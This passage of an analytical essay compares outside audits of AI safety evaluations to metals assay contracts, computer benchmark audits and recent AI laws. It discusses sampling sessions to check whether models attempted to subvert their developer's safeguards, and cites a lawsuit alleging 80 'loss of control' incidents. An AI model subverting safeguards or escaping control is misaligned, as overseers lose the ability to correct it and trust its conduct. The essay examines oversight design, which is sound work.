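A metals contract settles in advance the reserve sample, the exchange of results, the splitting limit, the umpire and the fee. The embedded assessments have only parts of this arrangement.

An AI company could easily provide a reserve sample, since it can copy a checkpoint exactly. But the assessors work on the company's premises and equipment, so the company holds both the material under test and the only copy. If a dispute arose six months later, others would have to trust the company not to have changed anything. The company could instead deposit an encrypted copy of the checkpoint and transcripts with a third party on the first day, or at least publish their hashes.

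The two sides also disclose their findings at different times. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before the public does, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is justified when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit. But the company can also use the time to fix only the examples in the report and then announce that the findings are out of date.

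The assessor can be influenced too, because in a review like METR's in 2025, the assessor reads the company's conclusion before reaching its own. Both sides could avoid this by writing down their answers to an agreed question, sending them to a neutral person, and opening them together. The company could still ask for redactions and corrections afterwards, but it could not change its original answer.

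#### No agreed tolerance

With a splitting limit, the parties know in advance which differences matter. Apollo's pilot has specific claims to test, which is a good start. One is that models have not attempted subversion, meaning working against the company's own safeguards, during internal use. Sampling can refute this claim but can't establish it. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no attempt. The upper bound on the share of sessions with an attempt is then 0.1%, so if OpenAI's employees run a million sessions a month, there could still have been 1,000 attempts that month.

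A claim both sides could test would include a rate, such as fewer than one attempt in 10,000 sessions, and a definition of an attempt. Supporting that rate at the 95% level would take about 30,000 randomly sampled sessions with no attempts. Without a specified rate, OpenAI can call three ambiguous sessions noise and Apollo can call them a refutation, and neither would be breaking the agreement.

#### Who acts as umpire

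Transluce's agreement has the most explicit route of appeal. Disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and then to OpenAI's executives and the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

The committee is independent of OpenAI's management and has had the authority since 2024 to delay a release over safety concerns. But it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, and OpenAI is a party to the dispute. A mine would not accept an umpire from the refiner's own board, however honourable its members. Another limitation is that the appeal concerns the conditions of the work. If Transluce and OpenAI agree on access but disagree about whether a test measures deception, there is no neutral laboratory to repeat the test.

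METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, without revealing what was redacted, and leaves readers to decide whom to believe. Such a statement would embarrass a company that redacted too much, but it can't resolve a dispute about the evidence itself, because readers have seen less than either side.

Disputes should be decided by an assessor whom both sides choose before the work begins, with the right to examine the same checkpoints and the unredacted evidence. The assessor would answer only the disputed question and publish the answer. Government institutes could do this, since companies already trust some of them with unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate, although it too depends on the companies for access.

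#### Who pays for a dispute

The metals trade's rule that the loser pays the umpire would work badly here. A small non-profit might abandon a sound objection because it could not afford to lose, while the fee would be trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A better rule would have the developer deposit the cost of one re-test in advance and let the umpire decide whether an objection was frivolous. A developer that expected few disputes would lose little by agreeing to this.

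### Audits and challenges for computer benchmarks

Computer manufacturers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they advertised speeds from tests they designed and ran themselves. In 1988 a group of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which sets standard tests for database systems.

A company still runs the TPC's test on its own machine, but for the main benchmarks an auditor certified by the TPC must approve the result before the company can publish it. The company pays the auditor. It must also publish a full disclosure report that gives the equipment, settings and price in enough detail for a competitor to repeat the test. Competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result. A technical board examines the challenge, and the member companies decide.

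The TPC also restricts what companies can say about results. In 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for claiming superiority over IBM in an advertisement without a published result to support the claim. The fine was trivial for Oracle, so the public reprimand probably mattered more.

MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models, relies more on competitors to check results. All companies submit by the same deadline, so nobody can adjust a result after seeing a rival's. Participants then examine each other's code and logs, and a review committee decides any objections before the organisers publish the results together. For the tests of running models, the organisers can also audit up to two submissions in each round, one drawn at random and the other picked by the committee.

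In a round with 20 submissions, each has only a 5% chance of being randomly audited. By the rule from inspection games, that would deter cheating only if the penalty were more than 19 times the gain. The 19 competitors would like to see the result withdrawn, and their scrutiny is probably the stronger deterrent. It works because they know the subject, can see the code, and have a deadline for objecting.

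AI developers could adopt most of this for ordinary benchmarks. They could submit scores by a common deadline, with the harness, the item-level results and a list of exclusions, and give rivals and outside assessors 60 days to object. Safety tests are harder, because transcripts about biological weapons or hacking shouldn't go to every competitor. Competitors also can't be relied on to object to every problem. They will look hard for an inflated score on a programming test, but if they all make little effort to elicit dangerous abilities, none of them gains by complaining about the others.

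### What the law requires

Most of the arrangements above exist because the companies agreed to them. The White House Accord, which OpenAI cites as a reason for its pilots, commits its signatories to independent assessment of their safety controls but isn't legally enforceable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by truthfully reporting little outside involvement. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a company attestation on that subject some legal weight. Finally, it protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities,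 which gives somebody who isn't on OpenAI's approved list another way to report a concern.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company could gain $100 million by making a false statement to release a model a few months early, the fine alone would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded 99%. At lower chances of detection, deterrence would also depend on the company's fear of damaging its reputation.

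State legislators have since turned to audits too, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with its 2026 auditing laws. The value of a mandatory audit depends on the same terms as that of a voluntary one. If the developer appoints and pays the auditor, chooses the systems and can remove evidence from the report, the law guarantees only that an audit takes place. A strong law would let the auditor choose the samples and interview staff privately, and would name someone other than the developer to settle disputes over access.

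The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose a systemic risk, but lets them do this themselves. A voluntary code of practice also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or other means, including the source code.

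These enforcement powers date from August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If that company stood to gain €100 million by concealing something, a 14% chance of detection would make concealment unprofitable, assuming the Commission imposed the full fine. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Unlike Transluce or Apollo, the Commission doesn't need the developer's agreement on which model to examine.

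The Commission's powers are meant for cases where something already looks wrong, so they don't replace routine checks. The Commission is the closest thing to an arbiter that the developer can't refuse, but it is also the enforcer, and a developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

A lawsuit can also open a company's records. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation that has not been tested in court. But if the case goes ahead, the state can seek internal messages and question employees under oath, including those OpenAI has not approved for interviews. That could take years, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved.
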